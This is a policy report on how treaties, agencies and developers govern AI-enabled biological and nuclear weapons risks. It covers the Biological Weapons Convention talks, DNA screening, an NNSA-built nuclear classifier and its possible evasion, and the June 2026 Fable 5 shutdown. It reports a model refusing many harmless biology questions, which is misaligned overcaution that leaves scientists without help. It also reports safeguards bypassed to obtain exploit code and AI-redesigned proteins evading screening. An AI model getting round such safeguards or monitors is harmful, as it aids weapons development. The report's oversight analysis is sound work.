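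Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol with inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. They did not seriously return to verification for two decades, until the 2022 review conference. According to GCSP, a policy centre in Geneva, a dispute over recent allegations prevented the members from agreeing on their usual article-by-article review at that conference. They did agree to set up the Working Group.

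The treaty offers two remedies for suspected cheating, consultations and a complaint to the Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The consultations settled nothing, and Russia then asked the Council to open an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

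### A scientific panel, so far only on paper

The Working Group's draft would create a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism:

| Part | Who sits on it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from every member state that wishes to send one | A broad yearly review |
| Reporting Committee | 25 experts chosen by the review conference, serving as individuals | Yearly findings and recommendations |
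| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, some of them from outside the mechanism | A report on one narrow question |

The design is a compromise. To reassure governments that fear a club of rich countries, everyone gets a seat in the Review Group, while a smaller committee does the detailed work. Both groups would adopt their reports by consensus but could include minority views, so a lone dissenter would have less reason to block a report. At a discussion in August 2026 described by UNIDIR (2026), speakers with experience of other advisory bodies thought that recording dissent was often more useful than hiding it. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations worldwide, had argued for a dedicated body to assess new technology continuously.

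A government could nominate a biologist from an AI institute to the Review Group. A temporary working group on AI could include someone who tests models there, and its chair could invite experts from companies. But every member must be a citizen of a state that has joined the Convention, and the working group could start only if no government objected in writing and someone funded it.

The mechanism would be too slow for assessing individual models. Under the 2025 draft, the Review Group would meet for four days early in the year, the Reporting Committee would then hold two three-day meetings, and governments would receive the results in December. Anthropic released three versions of its strongest model between June and November 2026. The scientists could still advise on trends, such as how much AI now helps people with little training, but AISI or the developer would have to examine each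 release.

A trial of such a panel has already discussed AI. In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy. In a general discussion and two breakout groups, they considered what AI might mean for biosecurity and for international cooperation (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran contributed, and an American from a national laboratory played the part of science adviser.

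The participants informally endorsed a report of the exercise, and the InterAcademy Partnership published a technical report that August. The trial showed that scientists from rival countries could discuss AI and biological weapons and accept a common account of the discussion. It was a much weaker test of whether they could advise governments, because they did not try to write recommendations. They also did not have to answer to a foreign ministry for the wording, which would probably give a real panel the most trouble.

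### The talks up to December 2026

The Working Group had hoped to finish in 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports that the December session ended with about half of the text agreed and no final report, and that the chair scheduled an extra session for February. When delegates met again in August 2026, they had ten left of the 60 working days the review conference had allowed for substantive talks.

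At the start of that session, the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, asked delegates to confirm text they had already accepted informally, and somebody objected to the first paragraph. He sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". The rest of the week went better, mostly in small private meetings. By the end, the support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. That figure measures only the amount of text, however, and the remaining 6.5 per cent contained the oldest disagreements.

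| Government | What it wanted in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Questioned the words "legally binding" in the text on verification; opposed money from donors that are not member states |
| Russia | Wanted the group to consider proposals already made, including its own for reports on military laboratories abroad |
| Iran | Preferred weaker wording on a code of conduct for scientists; submitted a paper on attacks against medical and biological facilities |
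| India | Wanted any verification to treat all members equally |
| China | Wanted the report at least to "acknowledge" the code of conduct, which comes from Tianjin |
| Netherlands | Wanted the EU to be able to contribute money, and said that it was otherwise unlikely to pay |

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the chair's draft. Ministers from the two countries had met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely, including on this treaty. But the American delegation also held out alone on some points, such as how to describe the regional and gender balance of the scientific experts, and once the United States and Iran both asked for more time on the same paragraph.

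Delegates made some of their clearest progress on the scientific mechanism. They settled when it would report, how states would replace committee members who left, and most of the rules for its leadership. The Review Group would report to governments every year, and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation. Delegates had still not agreed on how far consensus should govern the new bodies or what the yearly Meeting of States Parties should control. If governments had to approve each topic by consensus, a single government could keep AI models off the agenda.

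Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The tenth and last session opened on 7 December, with five days to adopt a report. In his message, Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough people and money, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

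Even an agreed report would contain only recommendations. The 2027 review conference would have to approve them, and someone would then have to recruit the scientists. The chair wanted the conference to put some measures into effect immediately, since a slower process could delay them until the following conference, in 2032. Lewis, who doubts that governments could negotiate a new agreement on AI and biological weapons, might still note that four years of work on an existing treaty had produced no binding limits.

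### Four proposals, and who would be responsible

In December 2025, INHR, a non-profit organisation active in Geneva, published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. The 20 recommendations place most of the responsibility on national governments. They came out of a dialogue that included retired generals, diplomats and company experts from 13 countries. Organisations from China, Russia, India, Britain and the United States endorsed them, including a research centre at Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Governments did not, but the endorsements suggest that specialists in rival countries can agree on what a careful government should do.

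INHR wants each government to be able to test both general-purpose models and models trained mainly on biological data. Red teams would look for dangerous abilities, and blue teams would find ways to block them. They would also test how a model works with robots and other software, since a model that seems safe alone might be less safe when connected to a laboratory. INHR warns testers not to make anything dangerous to prove that a danger exists, and suggests safe substitutes, much as Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in their laboratory trial.

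INHR also recommends that each government name one agency as the official technical contact on AI and biology for other governments and for its own security, health and AI institutions. This would help AISI more than a link to the four-person unit in Geneva. An AI institute that found a dangerous biological ability in a model would know which office to call at home, and that office would know its counterparts abroad. But INHR does not say which agency governments should choose or what the agency could force a developer to do.

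NTI has been working with AI institutes and RAND on the narrower problem of setting capability thresholds that different testers could share. A common threshold would make it harder for a developer to rewrite its own standard, as Anthropic did in 2026, or to publicize the result from the most lenient tester. The institutes and developers would be responsible for applying the threshold. But unless a regulator adopted it, a company could agree with the threshold and still release a model that crossed it.

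UNIDIR connects people who would otherwise have little reason to meet, and does not propose to control anything itself. In February 2026 it and the support unit held an online briefing for the Convention's member states. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office among the speakers, so the briefing was an informal link between an AI regulator and the biological treaty. An earlier UNIDIR briefing, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), covered AI tools that design molecules.

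UNIDIR also presented practical tools at its August events. RAND has a graded risk scale for biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins, so that officials can single out the most dangerous without restricting the rest. Researchers at VERTIC, a non-profit that works on verification, and King's College London borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards. They mapped the steps by which a state might acquire a biological weapon, listed what an outsider could observe at each step, and found important gaps in how much of this the members' existing voluntary reports would reveal.

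President Trump made the most ambitious proposal in his September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly. He said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain who would run it, what data it would use or what would happen if it detected a violation.

Some uses of AI to check compliance are plausible. Researchers in Hamburg are testing an AI model that monitors an industrial process, without revealing the company's methods, for signs that somebody has replaced the declared bacterial strain with a harmful one. SIPRI said in March 2026 that AI could support laboratory oversight, export controls and national reporting if governments dealt with issues such as data quality and human supervision. All these uses need reliable information from inside laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention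 does not require anyone to admit inspectors or install sensors, and software cannot detect a secret programme from reports that leave it out.

Trust would be as hard to obtain as data. Russia and Iran would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on the findings of a system trained by an American company, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept one based on a Chinese system. Members would need to agree on who could inspect the software, and human experts would have to check its findings before anyone accused a government.

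The negotiations since the speech have moved in a different direction. The draft report would assign verification to a new working group, which would consider inspections, declarations and new technology. Under the 2025 text, the group would report in time for the 2032 review conference. CBW Events' account of the August 2026 session records American doubts about legally binding verification but no American text on an AI system. If the AI proposal survives, the working group is the obvious place for the United States to explain it.

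### Health agencies, research committees and DNA makers

Since nobody enforces the Convention from day to day, other institutions deal with parts of the biological risk, usually for reasons of their own.

WHO becomes important once people fall ill. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and WHO's Director-General can declare one. WHO's doctors need to identify and contain a disease whether it came from an animal market or a terrorist. But UNIDIR's *Compliance and Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) explains that WHO and the UN agencies for food and animal health can supply expert information without ruling on whether a state has broken the Convention. WHO also lost reach when the United States, home of several leading AI developers, left in January 2026.

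Sharing samples is another weak point, because laboratories cannot study a pathogen they never receive. In September 2026, WHO's members were still negotiating rules for access to pathogens and for sharing the benefits, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Agricultural agencies would be mainly responsible for dealing with attacks on crops or livestock. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty have to cover attacks on crops, livestock and equipment, as well as the risks from AI.

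Research committees review experiments before they begin. A university's biosafety committee asks whether scientists can do the work without infecting themselves or their neighbours, while a dual-use committee asks whether somebody could misuse the results. The same people often do both jobs, though an experiment that is safe to run can still produce dangerous knowledge. In the United States, the main rules on dual-use research are conditions of federal funding, so a privately funded company may face no dual-use review.

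These committees were designed to review experiments, but a scientist can now spend weeks asking an AI model for designs before writing the research proposal that a committee would see. Reviewing every conversation would be impractical, but a university could ask applicants how they used AI and call in a specialist if an answer raised concerns.

Companies that make synthetic DNA turn genetic sequences, which customers send as text, into physical molecules. Before filling an order, careful companies compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and ask an expert to look at doubtful orders. Several large makers have done this voluntarily since 2009. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Switzerland, offers a free screening program and a map that now covers more than 50 regulatory frameworks.

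Dangerous customers can avoid voluntary screening by finding a supplier that does not screen. If DNA makers with 80 per cent of the market screened their orders and caught 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, they would stop 76 per cent of dangerous customers, but only if those customers chose suppliers at random. The American government decided in 2024 that suppliers must screen orders if they sell to federally funded researchers, and President Trump ordered a revision of those rules in May 2025. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary. INHR asks governments for rules that cover makers, customers and the manufacturers of desktop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

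AI can also weaken the screening. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could pass several screening programs unnoticed. They had warned the screeners before publishing, as security researchers do with a software flaw, and the improved programs caught most, but not all, of the altered sequences. No treaty body took part, and the fix depended on the researchers and screeners acting voluntarily.

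### From a model's answer to a DNA order

In a hypothetical case, a biologist who intends harm works at a small private company in one country, uses an AI model from a second and orders DNA from a third. The table follows the case from the first question to the investigation.

| Step | Who acts first | Which public body is responsible | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers a request for a design | AI developer | EU AI Office for a model on the EU market; in many countries, nobody | Only the developer sees the conversation |
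| The biologist plans the work | Employer | Research regulator or funder, if the rules cover the company | The company has no review committee |
| A DNA maker receives the order | DNA maker | Government of the maker's country, if its law requires screening | The maker does not screen, or does not recognise the sequence |
| The maker refuses | DNA maker | Police, if the maker tells them | Other makers do not hear of the refusal |
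| The biologist starts work with DNA from another maker | Nobody, unless somebody gives warning | Government of the biologist's country | Officials do not know where to look |
| People fall ill | Doctors | Health ministry, with help from WHO | Doctors take the outbreak for a natural one |
| Officials suspect an attack | Police | Prosecutor; for a suspected state, other governments and the Security Council | A veto, or evidence that nobody has kept |

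Almost every row assigns someone a task, but the hand-overs are weak. The developer may notice a suspicious conversation and close the account without knowing that the user has ordered DNA. The DNA maker may refuse an odd order without knowing that the customer spent a month asking a model about it. The conversation or the order alone might have an innocent explanation, but the two together would justify a visit from the police.

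The support unit in Geneva does not appear in the table, although the treaty it serves forbids what the biologist is doing. Article IV obliges each member, including the biologist's country, to prohibit and prevent such work on its territory, but the two companies that hold the evidence are abroad.

A single office in each country would be the best place to combine the evidence. It could be the contact agency INHR proposes or the regulator's duty desk in the earlier worked example. Developers and DNA makers would report serious cases to the office in their own country, which would warn the customer's government. The law would have to define a serious case, because a maker that reported every doubtful order would expose many honest scientists to suspicion. It would also have to protect customers' confidential research and require the office to delete records of people it had cleared.

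### Peaceful biology and Article X

Many governments see a drawback in such controls. Article X of the Convention gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. It also requires them to apply the treaty without hampering one another's development. A country that imports most of its laboratory supplies may see a new security check as another reason for a foreign official to refuse its orders.

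Safeguards against biological misuse can also hinder legitimate research. In SecureBio's tests, one Anthropic model still left many harmless biology questions unanswered even after it became more permissive in November 2026. A scientist at a rich university can ask a colleague instead, but a small laboratory studying a local disease might have no one else to ask. DNA screening can also delay orders from the people who most need to study dangerous organisms, such as vaccine researchers.

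The treaty limits exchange as well as promoting it. Article III forbids members to give anyone biological weapons or help in making them. Past review conferences have called for effective export controls to ensure that sensitive goods are used only for permitted purposes, but they have also stated that members should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. Both sides can therefore quote agreed language, which helps explain why they have argued for decades.

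Narrow controls would reduce the conflict. INHR confines its proposals to harms that could have a global impact, and RAND's graded scale would leave most biological tools unrestricted. A government could also require developers and DNA makers to review a refusal within days if a recognised laboratory asks. A private supplier does not itself breach Article X by refusing a customer, but if a government ordered the refusal, the customer's government could fairly ask that government to explain.

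Poorer countries would have more reason to accept controls if they gained something from them. The draft report would create a cooperation fund and networks for training and laboratories alongside the scientific mechanism. Some governments care mainly about the science and others mainly about the help, so delegates have rearranged paragraphs to make the decisions on science and cooperation mirror each other. But the fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and in August the United States opposed accepting them from non-members, which would exclude contributions from the EU. Few laboratories would pay for better security in return for a promise of help without money.

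The dispute over transfers came close to a settlement in August. Negotiators agreed on the main part of a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but left one of its two sub-paragraphs open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described transfer controls as deeply contested after the session. Some delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no equivalent of Article X. Moving the work there would avoid the dispute but abandon the offer of cooperation that gives many countries a reason to take part.

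## How governments divide the testing of AI models

A national government can impose requirements on AI developers if its legislature has passed the right law, but neither the OPCW nor the members of the Biological Weapons Convention collectively have that power. A few governments also hold secret knowledge about weapons that they would never share with an international body of nearly 200 members. The strongest links between AI bodies and weapons experts are therefore inside single countries, and the best-documented one concerns nuclear weapons.

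### Why an AI institute cannot mark every answer

Suppose a tester at an AI institute gets a model to describe in detail how part of a nuclear warhead works. A university physicist could judge whether the physics was sound, but probably not whether the device would explode, because governments keep the results of their nuclear tests secret. Even grading the model's answers is sensitive, because an official who tells a company which of them is right confirms secret information.

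American law also makes it risky for a company to write a thorough test of its own model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone writes it down, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers dispute how far the courts would uphold this rule. The people with the clearance to write such a test work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, and for its laboratories, so CAISI and the developers have to rely on them.

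Few countries have nuclear weapons experts who can test AI models. Of the ten members of the international network of AI institutes, only the United States, Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids these three to help countries without nuclear weapons make them. The network can share advice on how to test AI models, but it cannot circulate the answers to tests about nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a special agreement since 1958, and they could perhaps use it to share the results of AI tests too.

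### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic and the NNSA began to examine whether Claude models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from the models in a secure environment. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

The NNSA first wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it, and they turned it into the classifier. Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic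 developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifications of these prompts, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2 per cent of dangerous prompts it missed. Those made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been dangerous. In a set of 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless prompts could, by chance, flag none of those 80. That error rate would matter on a real service, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

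Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it raised false alarms. It flagged conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in discussing news from the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but someone who knew about the classifier and tried to evade it would be a harder test.

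The project let the NNSA give Anthropic, a private company, useful weapons knowledge without revealing secrets, and an agency for chemical or biological defence could copy the method. But the published arrangement gives the NNSA no authority over what Anthropic does next. Anthropic decides how much traffic to check and how to respond to flagged users. It also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members can choose whether to use it.

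### CAISI and its taskforce

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has few weapons scientists. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to draw on those at other agencies. The first members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects secret networks. Ten national laboratories, including PNNL, also took part (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

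A developer lends CAISI a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what it can do as well as what it refuses to do. Specialists from the taskforce can join the testing, in a classified setting if necessary. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre has since reached agreements with those three companies and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

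The other departments contribute their own expertise. The Energy Department has the NNSA and the national laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a memorandum by President Biden called on that department and others to test AI in classified settings. Homeland Security published a study of AI and CBRN threats in 2024, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, protects civilian government networks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put CAISI in charge of evaluating advanced models for national security risks, together with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks.

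On a RACI chart, the Action Plan would make CAISI accountable for testing but assign no one to the release decision. The plan is also a statement of policy, so it does not require companies to give anyone access to their models.

### What is in force in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second testing arrangement alongside CAISI's. This arrangement covers only what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

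Earlier drafts of the executive order were stronger. The law firm Taft says the original review period was 90 days (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) writes that Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, raised concerns.

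Officials finished the details of the voluntary tests in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). More than a month later, the government had still not published those details, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to possible gaps in coverage: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The definition is clearly too narrow for weapons, because it would exclude a model that could help with a warhead but was mediocre at hacking.

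The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres would be independent of the developers, which do not fund them, but less independent of the government, because several depend on Defense Department contracts.

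CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had a difficult year. In November, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its results. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

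The move could help coordination, because a White House office can settle disputes between departments, as one did over power-line permits in 2009. But critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials might alter or play down findings to please the industry. If CAISI neither publishes its results nor has any independence from the president, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that has happened.

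| American arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Voluntary | National security risks, including weapons |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Agencies lend experts | The same tests |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Policy; binds no company | CAISI's leading role in testing |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Binds agencies; companies may decline | Cyber abilities only |
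| Safety pact between Trump and AI companies, September 2026 | Voluntary | The companies' own precautions |
| Export control law | Binds companies | Exports and, on a disputed reading, foreigners' use of a model |

Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing" under the September pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

### How the government stopped a model in June

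Export law is the only binding instrument in the table, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to stop a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

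On 12 June, the department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had trained a new filter against the technique, and that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that access had been restored worldwide.

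Officials in Washington can stop a model within days, but it is less clear that this power is desirable in its current form. The evidence in the Fable 5 case came from another company, which both invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but their work had not led to any decision about release. Anthropic also found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed officials. No threshold had been published, so nobody could say whether Fable 5 had crossed one.

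Critics with very different views of regulation made similar complaints about the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government may need to license dangerous models but called this decision "entirely arbitrary". The R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, described it as the mandatory approval system that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks defended the decision as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

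The legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it a considerable stretch to treat a foreigner's use of a chatbot as an export. A customer sued on 23 June.

### Britain's institute and its partners

Britain's AISI is part of the science ministry and has several weapons and security partners. The defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has chemists and biologists at Porton Down who work with dangerous agents. AISI also runs a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains British warheads, is the equivalent of the NNSA's laboratories for nuclear questions.

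The UK has a better-funded version of the American design, in which a civilian institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), runs the tests and borrows people with classified knowledge. Developers take AISI seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), for example, lists it among the groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

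AISI still depends on developers' cooperation. If a model tested badly, ministers could call its developer's chief executive, and a company that depends on government goodwill might well listen. But ministers have no law designed to let them order a company to delay a release. Most of the leading developers are American, so even a new British law could do little more than keep a model off the British market.

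### The European Union's powers and their limits

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforcement powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses a "systemic risk" must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If its staff or outside experts examine a model and find serious and substantiated cause for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's inquiries into incidents with AI agents may be the first serious test of these powers.

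A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must comply with the law in another way. Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, the developer assesses whether the model would make an attack significantly easier to carry out or significantly more destructive. It must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, and go ahead only if the risk is within that limit. It must normally send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market.

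The AI Office does not have to approve this report. A developer could set a lenient limit, find that its model met it and start selling. The Office could then object, but customers would already be using the model. Being able to object late is still much better than having no power, unless the developer has published the weights.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exempts a model trained for one army, but the Act still covers a chatbot sold to the public, even if soldiers also use it. The exclusion therefore does not stop the AI Office from examining whether a commercial model could help a terrorist make a nuclear weapon.

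The EU's AI Office would struggle to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, partly because the EU's founding treaties leave each member state solely responsible for its own national security. France's atomic energy commission designs the country's warheads and could judge the answers, but the AI Act does not oblige it to share weapons secrets with the European Commission. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids from contractors to help with safety testing, including tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Contractors may know a great deal about chemistry and biology, but they are less likely to know how nuclear weapons are designed. For that, the European Commission would probably need a classified agreement with France, similar to the arrangement between the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic. The French scientists could give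 a short verdict and keep their reasons secret, though a company facing a recall of its model would have good grounds to demand those reasons in court.

### Who can stop a release?

Suppose a test in December 2026 shows that an unreleased American model can solve warhead design problems that only weapons scientists should be able to solve.

| Question | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
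| Must the developer hand over the model? | No | No | Yes, if it is on the EU market |
| Who can judge the nuclear answers? | NNSA | Atomic Weapons Establishment | French agencies, if they agree to help |
| Who can stop the release beforehand? | No agency with a clear power; possibly a court | Nobody with a clear power | The developer decides, within the law |
| Who can have the model withdrawn later? | Commerce Department, on disputed grounds | Nobody with a clear power | Commission |
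| Must anybody decide after a bad result? | No | No | The developer must; the Commission may |

The American column could be a little stronger for nuclear weapons than for hacking. According to Just Security, export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. That description fits a warhead better than a list of software flaws. But the rule concerns exports, so a company that could reliably identify its American customers might keep serving them.

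The Atomic Energy Act also lets the government ask a court to stop someone who is about to disclose nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. No court has decided whether releasing a model that can work out such secrets counts as disclosing them.

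Even if both powers applied, no official would have a duty to use them. The European Union comes closest to imposing such a duty, but the developer makes the only decision its system requires. Judged by duty, power and means, the United States lacks a duty to act and a clear power to do so, the United Kingdom lacks any power over the company, and the European Union lacks the means to test for nuclear risks.

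### Proposals for clearer authority

A few days before the government switched off two of Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block dangerous models. He wanted the decision to be based on outside assessment and the law to guard against political favouritism. According to Axios, OpenAI also wanted a fixed process for reviewing new models instead of case-by-case decisions.

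*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a federal law on frontier developers. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but would require a company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

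Authority over training would go further than any of the powers in the table. It matters because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the model could escape control, before its release. Evaluators inside a company would also learn of bad results without relying on the company to report them. For nuclear questions, they would need security clearance and a way to consult the NNSA, since an ordinary evaluator might not know whether a warhead design produced by the model was correct.

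Other proposals differ mainly in who would hold the authority:

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | One body for every AI risk | Weapons experts stay elsewhere; the bill also bans much AI development |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | The NNSA and national laboratories are already there | The department also promotes AI |
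| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | A new office in the Commerce Department | CAISI and the export office are already there | Weapons experts work for other departments |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first bill in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. It would also create a new department, which would be an obvious choice to lead the response to an escaped AI system but would have to borrow scientists for work on weapons, as CAISI does. The new department might not end quarrels between agencies, since the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security did not. A member of Congress who wanted the department but not the ban could not easily vote for this bill.

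In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI models. Their bill would bar developers from deploying such models without taking part in the department's testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. This would give the government access to the models, but the bill as introduced does not make a dangerous result by itself a reason to forbid deployment. The department would instead use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

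The Energy Department has the most nuclear expertise, but it also develops AI for science and has an interest in its success. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because its main job is to help American business. Congress has dealt with this kind of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry. A law could reduce the problem by letting one department test models and another decide what to do about the results, provided that the second department had to respond to the first one's findings.

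Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. Large developers can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than new competitors can, and an underfunded regulator may come to depend on the companies it supervises. In June, Anthropic promised government testers help from its staff and a significant amount of computing power. This is a generous gift to CAISI, which has $10 million a year, but also a reason for concern. However, this dependence arose under voluntary testing, and Congress could reduce it by funding CAISI adequately. Sacks also defended the June order, which gave officials more discretion than a law with published thresholds would.

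The plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Its prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

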